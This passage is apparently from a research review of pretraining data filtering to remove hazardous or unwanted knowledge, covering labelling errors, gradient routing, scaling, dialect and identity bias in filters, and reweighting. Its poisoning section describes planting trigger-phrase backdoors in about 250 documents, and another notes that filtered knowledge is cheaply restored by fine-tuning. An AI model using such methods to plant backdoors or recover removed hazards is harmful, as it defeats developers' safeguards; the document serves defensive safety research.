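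The training program masked the loss on medical tokens and, in some runs, also replaced the tokens with a placeholder. Rathi and Radford used compute to measure how much filtering slowed the learning of medicine. If a filtered model trained with compute C₁ predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount, C₂, the slowdown is C₁/C₂. For the largest model, the slowdown was more than 7,000 with token replacement and about 30 with document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on other subjects held up, apart from a slight drop in biology with token filtering.

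Filtering has to start early. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, it was about ten times less effective than filtering from the start.

Replacing medical tokens also made later safety training more effective, although Maini and colleagues had found that models trained only on safe text were slightly less safe. Rathi and Radford trained the finished models to refuse medical questions. The model with medical tokens replaced refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily distinguish a subject missing from its training data from one that was included. Toxic text is harder to recognise, because most of its words also occur in harmless text.

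### Flipping labels at random

To simulate a worse labeller, Rathi and Radford took the output of their best one and flipped each label with probability r. A flip makes a right label wrong, but it also makes a wrong label right. If the original accuracy is a, the new error rate is

error = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

With a = 0.89 and r = 0.1, this is 0.089 + 0.099, or 18.8%.

Models of up to 521 million parameters were trained at each noise level. A small increase in the error rate above the original 11% made the filter much less effective. Further increases did less and less damage, roughly following a power law.

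A rough calculation suggests why the first few flips matter so much. An unfiltered model that stopped after 11% of its training would have seen about 11% of the medical text. So if the labeller had let through a random 11% of medical tokens, the slowdown could hardly have been more than ninefold, but the largest model's was over 7,000-fold. Most of the labeller's original errors must therefore have done little to teach medicine. They may have been false alarms, borderline words, or tokens whose automatic labels were wrong. Randomly flipping a tenth of the labels, however, exposes the model to about a tenth of all medical tokens, including names of drugs and diseases that the labeller would hardly ever miss. This alone should limit the slowdown to about tenfold. After that, a few more flips make little difference because the model is already learning plenty of medicine.

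The calculation assumes that a model learns as much from scattered tokens as from intact passages, which may not be true. But it shows that a filter's error rate is a poor guide to its effect. Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones if they fall on text that hardly matters, or more harm, as in the earlier example of the labeller that passed politely worded abuse.

### A stricter threshold and more compute

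Rathi and Radford argue that developers can make a good filter from a poor labeller if they set the threshold to flag tokens on slight evidence and then train a larger model on the remaining tokens.

Suppose a poor labeller catches 80% of medical tokens and wrongly flags 5% of the others. At a stricter threshold, it catches 99% but flags 45% of the others. The remaining medical text falls from 20% to 1% of the original amount, a twentyfold reduction, while the remaining ordinary text falls from 95% to 55%, a reduction of less than half. A larger model learns more from each example, so it can make up for much of the missing ordinary text, but it has very little medical text to learn from.

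The developer could also replace the lost ordinary text by collecting about 1.7 times as much raw text. The classifier would then miss 1.7 times as much medical text, but that would still be less than a tenth of what got through at the original threshold.

In the experiments, stricter thresholds gave a better combination of high loss on medicine and low loss on other subjects if the models were large enough. At any given size, though, stricter thresholds made the models worse on every subject. The damage would also be uneven in practice, because a medical labeller is likely to flag biology by mistake much more often than poetry.

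The evidence that adjusting the threshold can make up for a poor labeller is indirect. Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best labeller, which lowered its precision but did not change how well it ranked tokens. A labeller that ranks tokens badly would have to discard much more ordinary text to reach the same recall. If it fails to recognise some kinds of text it should flag, even a very strict threshold may not help. In a separate test, they had labellers of different quality each flag exactly 20% of tokens, and the better labellers made better filters.

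Discarding text also does more harm when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. Mohri (2026) studied this situation for ordinary quality filters in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* and suggests that filters that help at small scale may eventually do worse than no filter. If so, a large model can tolerate a lot of junk that a quality labeller passes by mistake, and wrongly rejecting good text becomes the more harmful error, though this doesn't apply to hazard labels.

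### Labellers that outperform their labels

Developers would need less drastic thresholds if a labeller could be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI named this weak-to-strong generalisation in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and GPT-4 became more accurate than the model that had supplied the labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

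(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

A value of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a value of 1 means that it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. GPT-4 recovered a good part of the gap on standard language tasks, but little of it when the labels recorded which chatbot answers people prefer. As with other noisy labels, a student is most likely to improve on its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are too irregular for the student to learn.

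In an experiment with their medical labels, Rathi and Radford trained a weak labeller based on a 13-million-parameter model, had it label half of their training data, and trained the 224-million-parameter labeller on the result. The weak labeller's mistakes followed patterns, unlike the random flips. The larger labeller was more accurate than the weak one on tokens but consistently less accurate on documents.

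The reason for the difference is unclear, but the number of labels may help explain it. The full training data had 8.2 million labelled tokens from only 128,000 documents, so a token labeller has many more examples over which to average out mistakes. The experiment compared only the labellers and didn't test how much medicine a language model would learn from a corpus labelled this way.

Token labellers can also learn from coarse labels. In another test, Claude labelled whole sentences or documents, and every token in them inherited the label. Labellers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens. Filters that used these labellers were slightly less effective, and the difference grew with model size.

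All of these labels came from models far more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford were training. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its text. Rathi and Radford leave open how capable an annotator has to be to label text reliably for a model of a given size.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another approach is to limit what the model learns from text the labeller misses. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, directs what a model learns about the data developers want it to forget into a small group of parameters that can be deleted after training. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking and tested how well it works when some labels are wrong.

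Training normally alternates between two passes. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. In the backward pass, the training program works out the gradient, which tells it how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. For selective gradient masking, Shilov and colleagues reserve a few parameters in every layer for the forget set. They also split the corpus into three parts and treat each one differently:

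- Text that the labeller confidently assigns to the forget set goes through the whole model in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the program sets the gradients of all unreserved parameters to zero, so this text changes only the reserved ones.
- For text that is confidently labelled as acceptable, the program switches off the reserved parameters in the forward pass. The rest of the model learns to work without them.
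- All other text trains the whole model in the usual way. This part includes any forget text that the labeller missed.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The version that Cloud and colleagues tested blocks the learning signal inside the network instead of masking the final gradients. Blocking the signal there disturbs the updates to other parameters and lets more of the forget text influence the part of the model that remains.

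Although missed text trains the whole model, Cloud and colleagues proposed that it would not defeat the method, because the reserved parameters would absorb most of what the model learned from it. If the forget set is Spanish, for example, labelled Spanish text has already trained the reserved parameters to predict Spanish, so they respond strongly to an unlabelled Spanish story. Because they already do much of the predicting, most of the correction goes to them, and the other parameters change less.

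Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect by turning off all masking and measuring the size of the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved parameters than English text did, which supports the explanation. In the other parameters, the gradients for the two languages were about the same size, with those for English slightly larger, which suggests that the explanation is incomplete. The researchers think the direction of the gradients probably matters too.

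### Removing Spanish, then biology

The main test of missed text used 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and Spanish. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on them, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer. They then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories.

When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens went through ordinary training. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all of the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The unlabelled text therefore had about the same effect as 0.7% of that amount would have had in an ordinary model. A filter would have had to miss only 0.13% of the Spanish text to do as well.

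This comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because deleting parameters can leave a model giving Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which makes it seem to know less Spanish than it does. The researchers corrected for this in their other main tests but not in this one. The method also slowed the learning of English. When the labeller missed 1% of the Spanish, the finished model's English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered text 80% of the way through its training. With perfect labels, there would be no reason to prefer the method to filtering.

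The unlabelled Spanish was a random sample, like Rathi and Radford's random flips. The missed stories therefore resembled the labelled ones, and the reserved parameters had already learned from thousands of similar examples. A real labeller might miss all the stories on one subject or in one dialect. The reserved parameters would then have had little training on that kind of text, and the rest of the model might learn more of it.

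In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, with one topic per article, so biology in an article about medicine or the environment was labelled acceptable. These errors are systematic, unlike the withheld labels in the Spanish experiment.

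The researchers compared selective gradient masking with two filters. The narrow filter removed biology articles, and the broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The table shows what share of an unfiltered model's training compute would have been enough to match each model's predictions.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
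| Narrow filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Broad filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and, by this measure, preserved nearly twice as much of the related sciences as the broad filter. It reduced general knowledge by as much as a 5% to 6% cut in training compute would. The filters score above 100% because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps, with text on other subjects replacing what was removed.

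The Wikipedia test shows that the method can work when the labelling errors are not deliberately randomized, but it is a limited test of systematic error because the same classifier also selected the biology articles for the exam. If the classifier always files some kind of biology under another topic, the model could have learned that material well without any effect on the biology score. A 3.7% share is also far higher than expected for a real hazard, so the reserved parameters had more labelled text to learn from than they would in practice.

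Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added four small modules to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp. Text on one of these subjects always updates that subject's module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in their 800-million-parameter experiment). Updating the rest of the model more often helps it learn the subject but makes the subject harder to remove.

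Developers can then switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else, without training a separate model for each group. For five combinations of subjects, this takes a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. When only some of the text on a subject had labels, switching off its module removed the subject far better than filtering did. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies a similar method to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.

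In this 2026 paper, when a detector catches unwanted behaviour, the training program updates only the removable part of the model and doubles the size of the update.

### Whether scale helps

The filtering experiments suggest that missed text does less damage as models grow, although Shilov and colleagues worry that it does more. The slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured grew with each increase in model size. Roland and colleagues found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, both for filtering and for their removable modules. Shilov and colleagues found that the share of missed Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

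In a similar study involving the UK government's AI Security Institute, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by their effect on a protein correlated with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered training data and by 0.071, or 36% as much, with viral proteins removed. On other proteins, both groups of models improved almost equally.

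This study provides little evidence about labelling errors, because the labels came from a taxonomy database and were presumably almost all correct. But it suggests what a model would learn from text the labeller missed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of virus from the training data, the models got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest. If a labeller misses one narrow subject, the model may therefore learn that subject without learning much of the surrounding field. Most of the effect came from a single family, the retroviruses, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so repeating the experiment could change the details.

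In all of these studies, a filter gets more effective if the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens. The filtered models can still improve in absolute terms, as the protein models did. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. A developer who wants to keep a model below some fixed level of dangerous knowledge can't rely on a widening gap, because a large filtered model may have more of that knowledge than a small unfiltered one.

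Results on poisoning seem to contradict the optimistic view. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents in the training data to make the model misbehave. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. An attack counted as successful if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

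The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. In a second experiment, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

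Shilov and colleagues cite this result as a reason to doubt filtering. They argue that if a fixed number of bad documents is enough, labellers have to become more accurate as the corpus grows, just to keep the number of missed documents constant. The argument is reasonable, but Souly and colleagues tested planted documents, which differ from mislabelled ones in several ways.

The poisoned documents all taught the same simple association, and the trigger appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so no amount of clean text could contradict it. Medicine, by contrast, consists of many separate facts, so a document on kidney stones that the classifier misses does little to help a model answer questions about malaria. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents.

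The two kinds of experiment also define success differently. Poisoning studies check whether a model produces gibberish, while filtering studies compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one, which also improves with size. Filtered models of every size could learn the same few facts from a fixed number of missed documents, and the large ones could still be further behind their unfiltered counterparts than the small ones are.

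The number of missed examples doesn't explain the disagreement. A labeller with constant recall misses a constant share of the forget set, so the amount of missed text grows twentyfold when the corpus does. The larger models in the filtering experiments therefore saw more missed text than the smaller ones, but the gap still widened.

For a real hazard, the answer probably depends on how much a person would need to learn from the model. A broad field such as virology is closer to the medical experiments. A single procedure that many documents describe in similar words may be closer to the trigger phrase, and a labeller that fails to recognise that procedure would miss all of them. If one in 800 of the 200,000 hazardous documents missed in the earlier example covered the same procedure, that would be 250 documents. It is unknown whether 250 would be enough for a model to learn the procedure,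 because none of these studies trained models of different sizes on a fixed number of missed hazardous documents.

Rathi and Radford raise a similar concern about their own results. They suggest that the trend could reverse in sufficiently capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the classifier misses or from material in a user's prompt.

People with access to a model's parameters can also restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological text, far more than models with safeguards added after pretraining usually do. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost only about $50 for someone who already had suitable text. Restoring the lost abilities of their own largest protein model cost less than $80.

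Studies differ on how model size affects recovery. In the protein study, larger models needed more fine-tuning data to recover, both in absolute terms and as a share of their pretraining data. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. In Rathi and Radford's setup, the same amount of fine-tuning data would be a smaller share for a larger model.

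## Errors that fall on particular dialects, groups and subjects

Most of the experiments described so far spread labelling errors at random, since random errors are easy to create and control, but real labellers make many of their mistakes on particular kinds of text. Auditors have looked for these patterns mainly in toxicity and quality filters, by comparing how often a filter removes text by or about different groups of people.

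### Where the patterns come from

A labeller can pick up any feature that separates the classes in its training examples, even one that isn't part of the label's definition. Suppose developers collect 1,000 forum comments containing the word "gay", 600 of them abusive, and label every one correctly. A crude classifier could get 60% of them right by flagging every comment that contains the word. But if only 5% of web pages containing the word are abusive, 95% of its flags on those pages will be wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts 2018 research showing that the names of identities can become false signals of toxicity in this way.

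A classifier can also wrongly flag text because of its dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even with perfect training labels, a classifier may learn and exaggerate a link between abuse and African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. It cites false-alarm rates of up to 46% on text in this dialect.

A filter can also favour some groups because of the text chosen to train it. OpenAI built the quality filter for its GPT-3 model by treating Wikipedia articles, books and pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), by Gururangan and colleagues, tested this filter on text from different schools. The filter favoured text from larger, wealthier and more urban schools, according to a summary by Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) in *Who's in and who's out?* The filter may have been doing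 what its developers trained it to do, which was to find text like their chosen sources.

Some definitions ignore context. A word list flags a slur whether the writer is using it, quoting it or reporting on it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran a list of hate-speech terms over samples of Common Crawl. The five most frequent matches included "slave", "of white" and "married to", so the list would flag a history of the slave trade and many wedding notices. Classifiers can take context into account, but they don't always do it well. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found that the toxicity classifier for Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

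Other errors start with the people who label the examples. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive, and that models trained on such labels repeated the bias. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect labelled fewer of these tweets offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found that, in all five cases, they predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for African American English than for standard American English.

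### Mistakes and disagreements

The dialect experiment suggests that some annotators made a mistake they would correct if they knew more about the writer. But telling them the writer's dialect is not a reliable remedy, because it can also reinforce their prejudices, as the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) points out. Some disagreements also remain no matter how much the annotators know.

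*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) compared annotators' toxicity ratings with their beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave anti-Black language scores that were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on that scale. Measuring a labeller's accuracy therefore involves deciding whose judgement counts as correct.

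Hiring more annotators doesn't resolve disagreements between groups. Suppose a third of the possible annotators belong to a group that a text insults. If 80% of them find it offensive but only 10% of the others do, a third of all annotators object. A majority vote will usually pass the text, and a larger panel makes that more likely. For the insulted group, the label behaves like a systematic error, even though every annotator answered honestly.

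To make such disagreements explicit, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and decide whether to remove each one. The students could also explain what harm might come from keeping or removing it. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46, because they voted to keep most sentences and would often have agreed by chance. The table gives the most common reasons on each side, with the number of sentences for each.

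| Subject | Reason to remove | Reason to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Sexualised commodification (41) | Visibility of sex workers (22) |
| Race | Racialised objectification (32) | Representation of a group (37) |
| Politics | Slanted framing (17) | Political viewpoint (54) |
| Risk | Invitation to risky behaviour (35) | Practical information (76) |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination (14) | First-person testimony (16) |

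The wart sentence is a plain labelling error, since hardly anyone would defend removing it. With the sentences on sex work, the researchers' own decisions were inconsistent. They marked an advertisement for webcam performers for removal but chose to keep one for call girls in Hyderabad. A labeller can't learn a consistent rule from such decisions, and a developer has to choose a policy before checking whether the labeller follows it.

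The two students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that pretraining filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate of the filters' share of false alarms on the web. They also acknowledge that two students can't represent the range of views among the public.

### The first audits

The best-known early audit concerns C4, a corpus that Google researchers made from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They deleted every page containing any word on a public list of "bad" words, compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions.

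The list removed about 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. Long documents are more likely to contain a listed word, whatever their subject. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine, law and politics.

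The word list removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model assigned to African American English and 32% of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model was trained on census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations. In a sample of removed pages, most of those mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither.

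The dialect model also makes systematic errors. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of African American English check documents from C4 that the same model had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The paper's document counts imply that the word list removed 37% of the documents assigned to the dialect, close to the earlier 42%. The large difference in removal rates therefore holds for documents the model assigns to the dialect, but part of it may come from keyword spam and song lyrics.

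Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that methods for making a model less toxic also made it less useful on African American English and on text that mentions minority identities. They traced this to accidental correlations in the toxicity data, of the kind described above. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that, after detoxification, human raters' scores differed substantially from Perspective's on text that Perspective scored above 0.75. Detoxification had probably removed much of the text that was actually toxic, so false alarms made up a larger share of what still scored high. The raters didn't agree closely with one another either. Their Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.49.

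Similar patterns can appear in a filter that doesn't target toxicity. DataComp, a benchmark for building image datasets, includes a pool of captioned images from the web. Its standard filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to keep the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match best. Hong and colleagues ran this filter on 12.8 million pairs.

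English captions made up 35.5% of the pool and passed 48% of the time, so they made up about 57% of what remained, as would be expected from a model trained on English captions. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than those that mentioned other identities. Hong and colleagues also ran face-recognition software on 100,000 images and examined the roughly 11,000 that had a single face. By the software's labels, men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. They call this exclusion amplification, because filtering further reduces the share of a group that was already underrepresented.

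The results don't all go in that direction. Girls' faces passed more often than boys', and images that CLIP associated with Black faces passed more often than those it associated with White faces. The audit can't distinguish bias in CLIP from differences between websites. If some sites write more descriptive captions than others, even a filter that judged captions perfectly would favour the people who appear on those sites.

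### Filters compared on the same text

These audits each examined one filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven on the same five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. They identified people named in the documents, looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for some minorities in Western countries.

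| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

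Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men. But it removed so little that women's share of all mentions hardly changed, falling from 21.5% to 21.4%. The Reddit-based quality filter raised it to 24.7%. A ratio of removal rates can therefore mislead readers about how much a filter changes the corpus. Some of the removals may also be correct, since the occupation that the harm filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

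The harm filters also often flagged different sentences. Another classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The quality filters did little to remove harmful text. The Reddit-based one kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a harm filter had flagged, so flagged sentences became about a quarter more common.

### Labellers built on language models

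Newer labellers are trained on the judgements of large language models, which could in principle recognise quotation, irony and dialect. Evidence so far suggests that these labellers repeat much of the older ones' pattern of errors, though it is hard to tell how strongly.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on equal numbers of web documents that a dialect model assigned with high probability to African American English and to White-aligned English. Thirteen filters gave the African American English documents lower average scores. Three of the methods tested (FineWeb-Edu's labeller, AskLLM and QuRating) rely on language models. Two of the three exceptions were older classifiers that used Wikipedia as their example of good text, so at most one exception relied on a language model.

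FineWeb-Edu had the smallest share of African American English among the corpora examined, at 0.0009% of documents compared with 0.03% in FineWeb. This implies that its labeller accepted such documents at about a thirtieth of its average rate. Most of them are probably not educational, so the labeller may be working as intended. The dialect model is also often wrong when it is most confident, so some of the low scores could be deserved. The White-aligned documents were about 50% longer on average, which may have made the labeller more likely to accept them.

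Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three guardrails, which are language models that check requests to a deployed system and its answers. Each has about 8 billion parameters and comes from a different organisation. The researchers took 72,659 sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged and counted how many the guardrails also flagged.

| Guardrail | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions | Mentions of men | Mentions of women |
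|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The differences are large and consistent, but they apply only to sentences that a filter had already flagged. Comparing only flagged sentences can create a difference between groups that doesn't exist across all sentences. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and a list of sexual terms flags 100 of each. A toxicity classifier flags another 100 sentences about the first group and another 300 about the second. The word list flags 1% of all sentences about each group, but it flags half of the first group's flagged sentences and only a quarter of the second's. The guardrails' labels matched those of a list of sexual terms more closely than those of the other filters, so a similar effect could explain part of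 the gap. It could also help explain the most extreme figure in the audit, that Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences about Central Americans, since the list of sexual terms had flagged 99.3% of them.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) provides independent evidence that language models are biased against people because of their dialect. It tested ten models from several parts of the world. Nine linked African American English to negative adjectives when the speaker was a neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a roommate. An annotator model with these associations could easily pass them on to a labeller, although judging a speaker is a different task from scoring a web page.

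The best counter-evidence concerns languages. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, translated about five million web documents from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with English classifiers, including FineWeb-Edu's, and trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. Selecting text this way did not appear to favour English-speaking cultures. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the selected text scored 61.6% on a test of cultural knowledge, compared with 61.4% for a model trained with a native multilingual filter. The score was 59.3% when the network had learned from English documents alone.

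These scores show only that one model-based filter did no more damage than another, since both could discard the same kinds of local writing. Other developers could copy the researchers' practice of keeping the top 10% of documents in each language, which preserved each language's share. Their classifier gave lower scores to languages missing from its training data, even though it could still tell encyclopaedic text from ordinary web pages, so a single threshold for all languages would have removed far more text in those languages.

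### Repairing the balance in DALL·E 2

Separate thresholds require developers to name the groups in advance and sort every document into one of them. OpenAI used reweighting, a more automatic method, for its 2022 image generator, DALL·E 2.

OpenAI wanted to remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. It started with a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. To reduce false alarms, it had people label images that the current classifier had flagged at a very low threshold. To find missed images, it trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful examples they tended to miss, and had people label similar images from the unlabelled collection.

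The final filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless. OpenAI accepted this because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

OpenAI then compared two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one trained on the full data and one on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering and found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. It suspected that the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased against images of women.

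These percentages seem too small to explain the change in the pictures. If 70% of the original images of chief executives had shown men, removing 6% of the men and 14% of the women would have raised the figure only to about 72%. The filters may have removed a far larger share of the pictures of female executives than of women in general, or the model may have amplified a small imbalance. The word counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

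### How reweighting works

OpenAI uses an example to explain how reweighting can correct an imbalance caused by filtering. A dataset has 50 photos of cats and 50 of dogs, and a filter removes half of the cat photos and three-quarters of the dog photos. That leaves an average of 25 cat photos and 12.5 dog photos, so cats make up two-thirds of the data. Counting each remaining dog photo twice in the training loss restores the balance.

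In a real dataset, nobody has sorted the images into cats and dogs. OpenAI therefore trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, given equal numbers from each. The weight of an image is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered data and 1/3 of the filtered data. The probability that a dog photo came from the unfiltered data is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 60%, so its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For a cat photo, the probability is (1/2)/(1/2 + 2/3), or about 43%, and the weight is 0.75. Each dog photo therefore counts twice as much as each cat photo, which restores the balance of the unfiltered data, even though nobody specified which animals the classifier should look for.

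OpenAI continued training the filtered model with these weights. The model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model on the prompts where OpenAI had seen a bias. In the captions of the weighted data, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. The second classifier used only the images, so the improvement in the captions is a reasonably independent check, though it covers only a hand-picked list of words.

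### What reweighting can't do

The second classifier has to be weak. With equal samples, a perfect one would give each image the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution and q the filtered one. Since q(x) = p(x)a(x)/Z, where a(x) is the filter's acceptance function and Z the share it accepts overall, this weight equals Z/a(x). Multiplying the filtered distribution by it gives

q(x) × Z/a(x) = p(x)

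This is the original distribution wherever a(x) is above zero. Exact weights would undo the filter as far as the surviving data allow, by giving the largest weights to the kinds of image the filter removed most often. A violent image that the filter missed would therefore count many times over. OpenAI avoided this by using a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, hoping it would recognise broad categories but not the filter's exact rule.

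In the earlier corpus with four kinds of text, the labeller accepted crude bad text only 5% of the time, so the exact weight for that text is 0.872/0.05, or about 17. By contrast, a weaker classifier that could recognise only dialect would give dialect a weight of 1.45 and everything else 0.98.

| Kind of text | Original corpus, or exact weights | After filtering | Weights based on dialect only |
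|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good | 80% | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| Good, in dialect | 5% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Crude bad | 10% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Polite bad | 5% | 5.2% | 5.1% |

The dialect weights restore the dialect without bringing back the crude text, but they do nothing about the polite bad text that the labeller missed. This result depends on all the dialect text being good, because the weights would also increase any abusive dialect text that had passed the filter. A developer who trains the second classifier automatically, as OpenAI did, also can't be sure in advance that it will respond to dialect rather than crudeness.

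Reweighting can't restore a kind of text that the filter has removed entirely, and a very low acceptance rate is almost as bad. Suppose a filter keeps 1,000 of a million documents of one kind and half of everything else. To restore the original proportions, each of those 1,000 must count 500 times as much as any other document, which is much like repeating it 500 times. DALL·E 2's predecessors sometimes reproduced training images, and OpenAI found that the reproduced images all had many near-duplicates in the data. Heavy weights could well cause the same kind of memorisation, and memorising the 1,000 documents wouldn't teach the model what was in the 999,000 that were removed.

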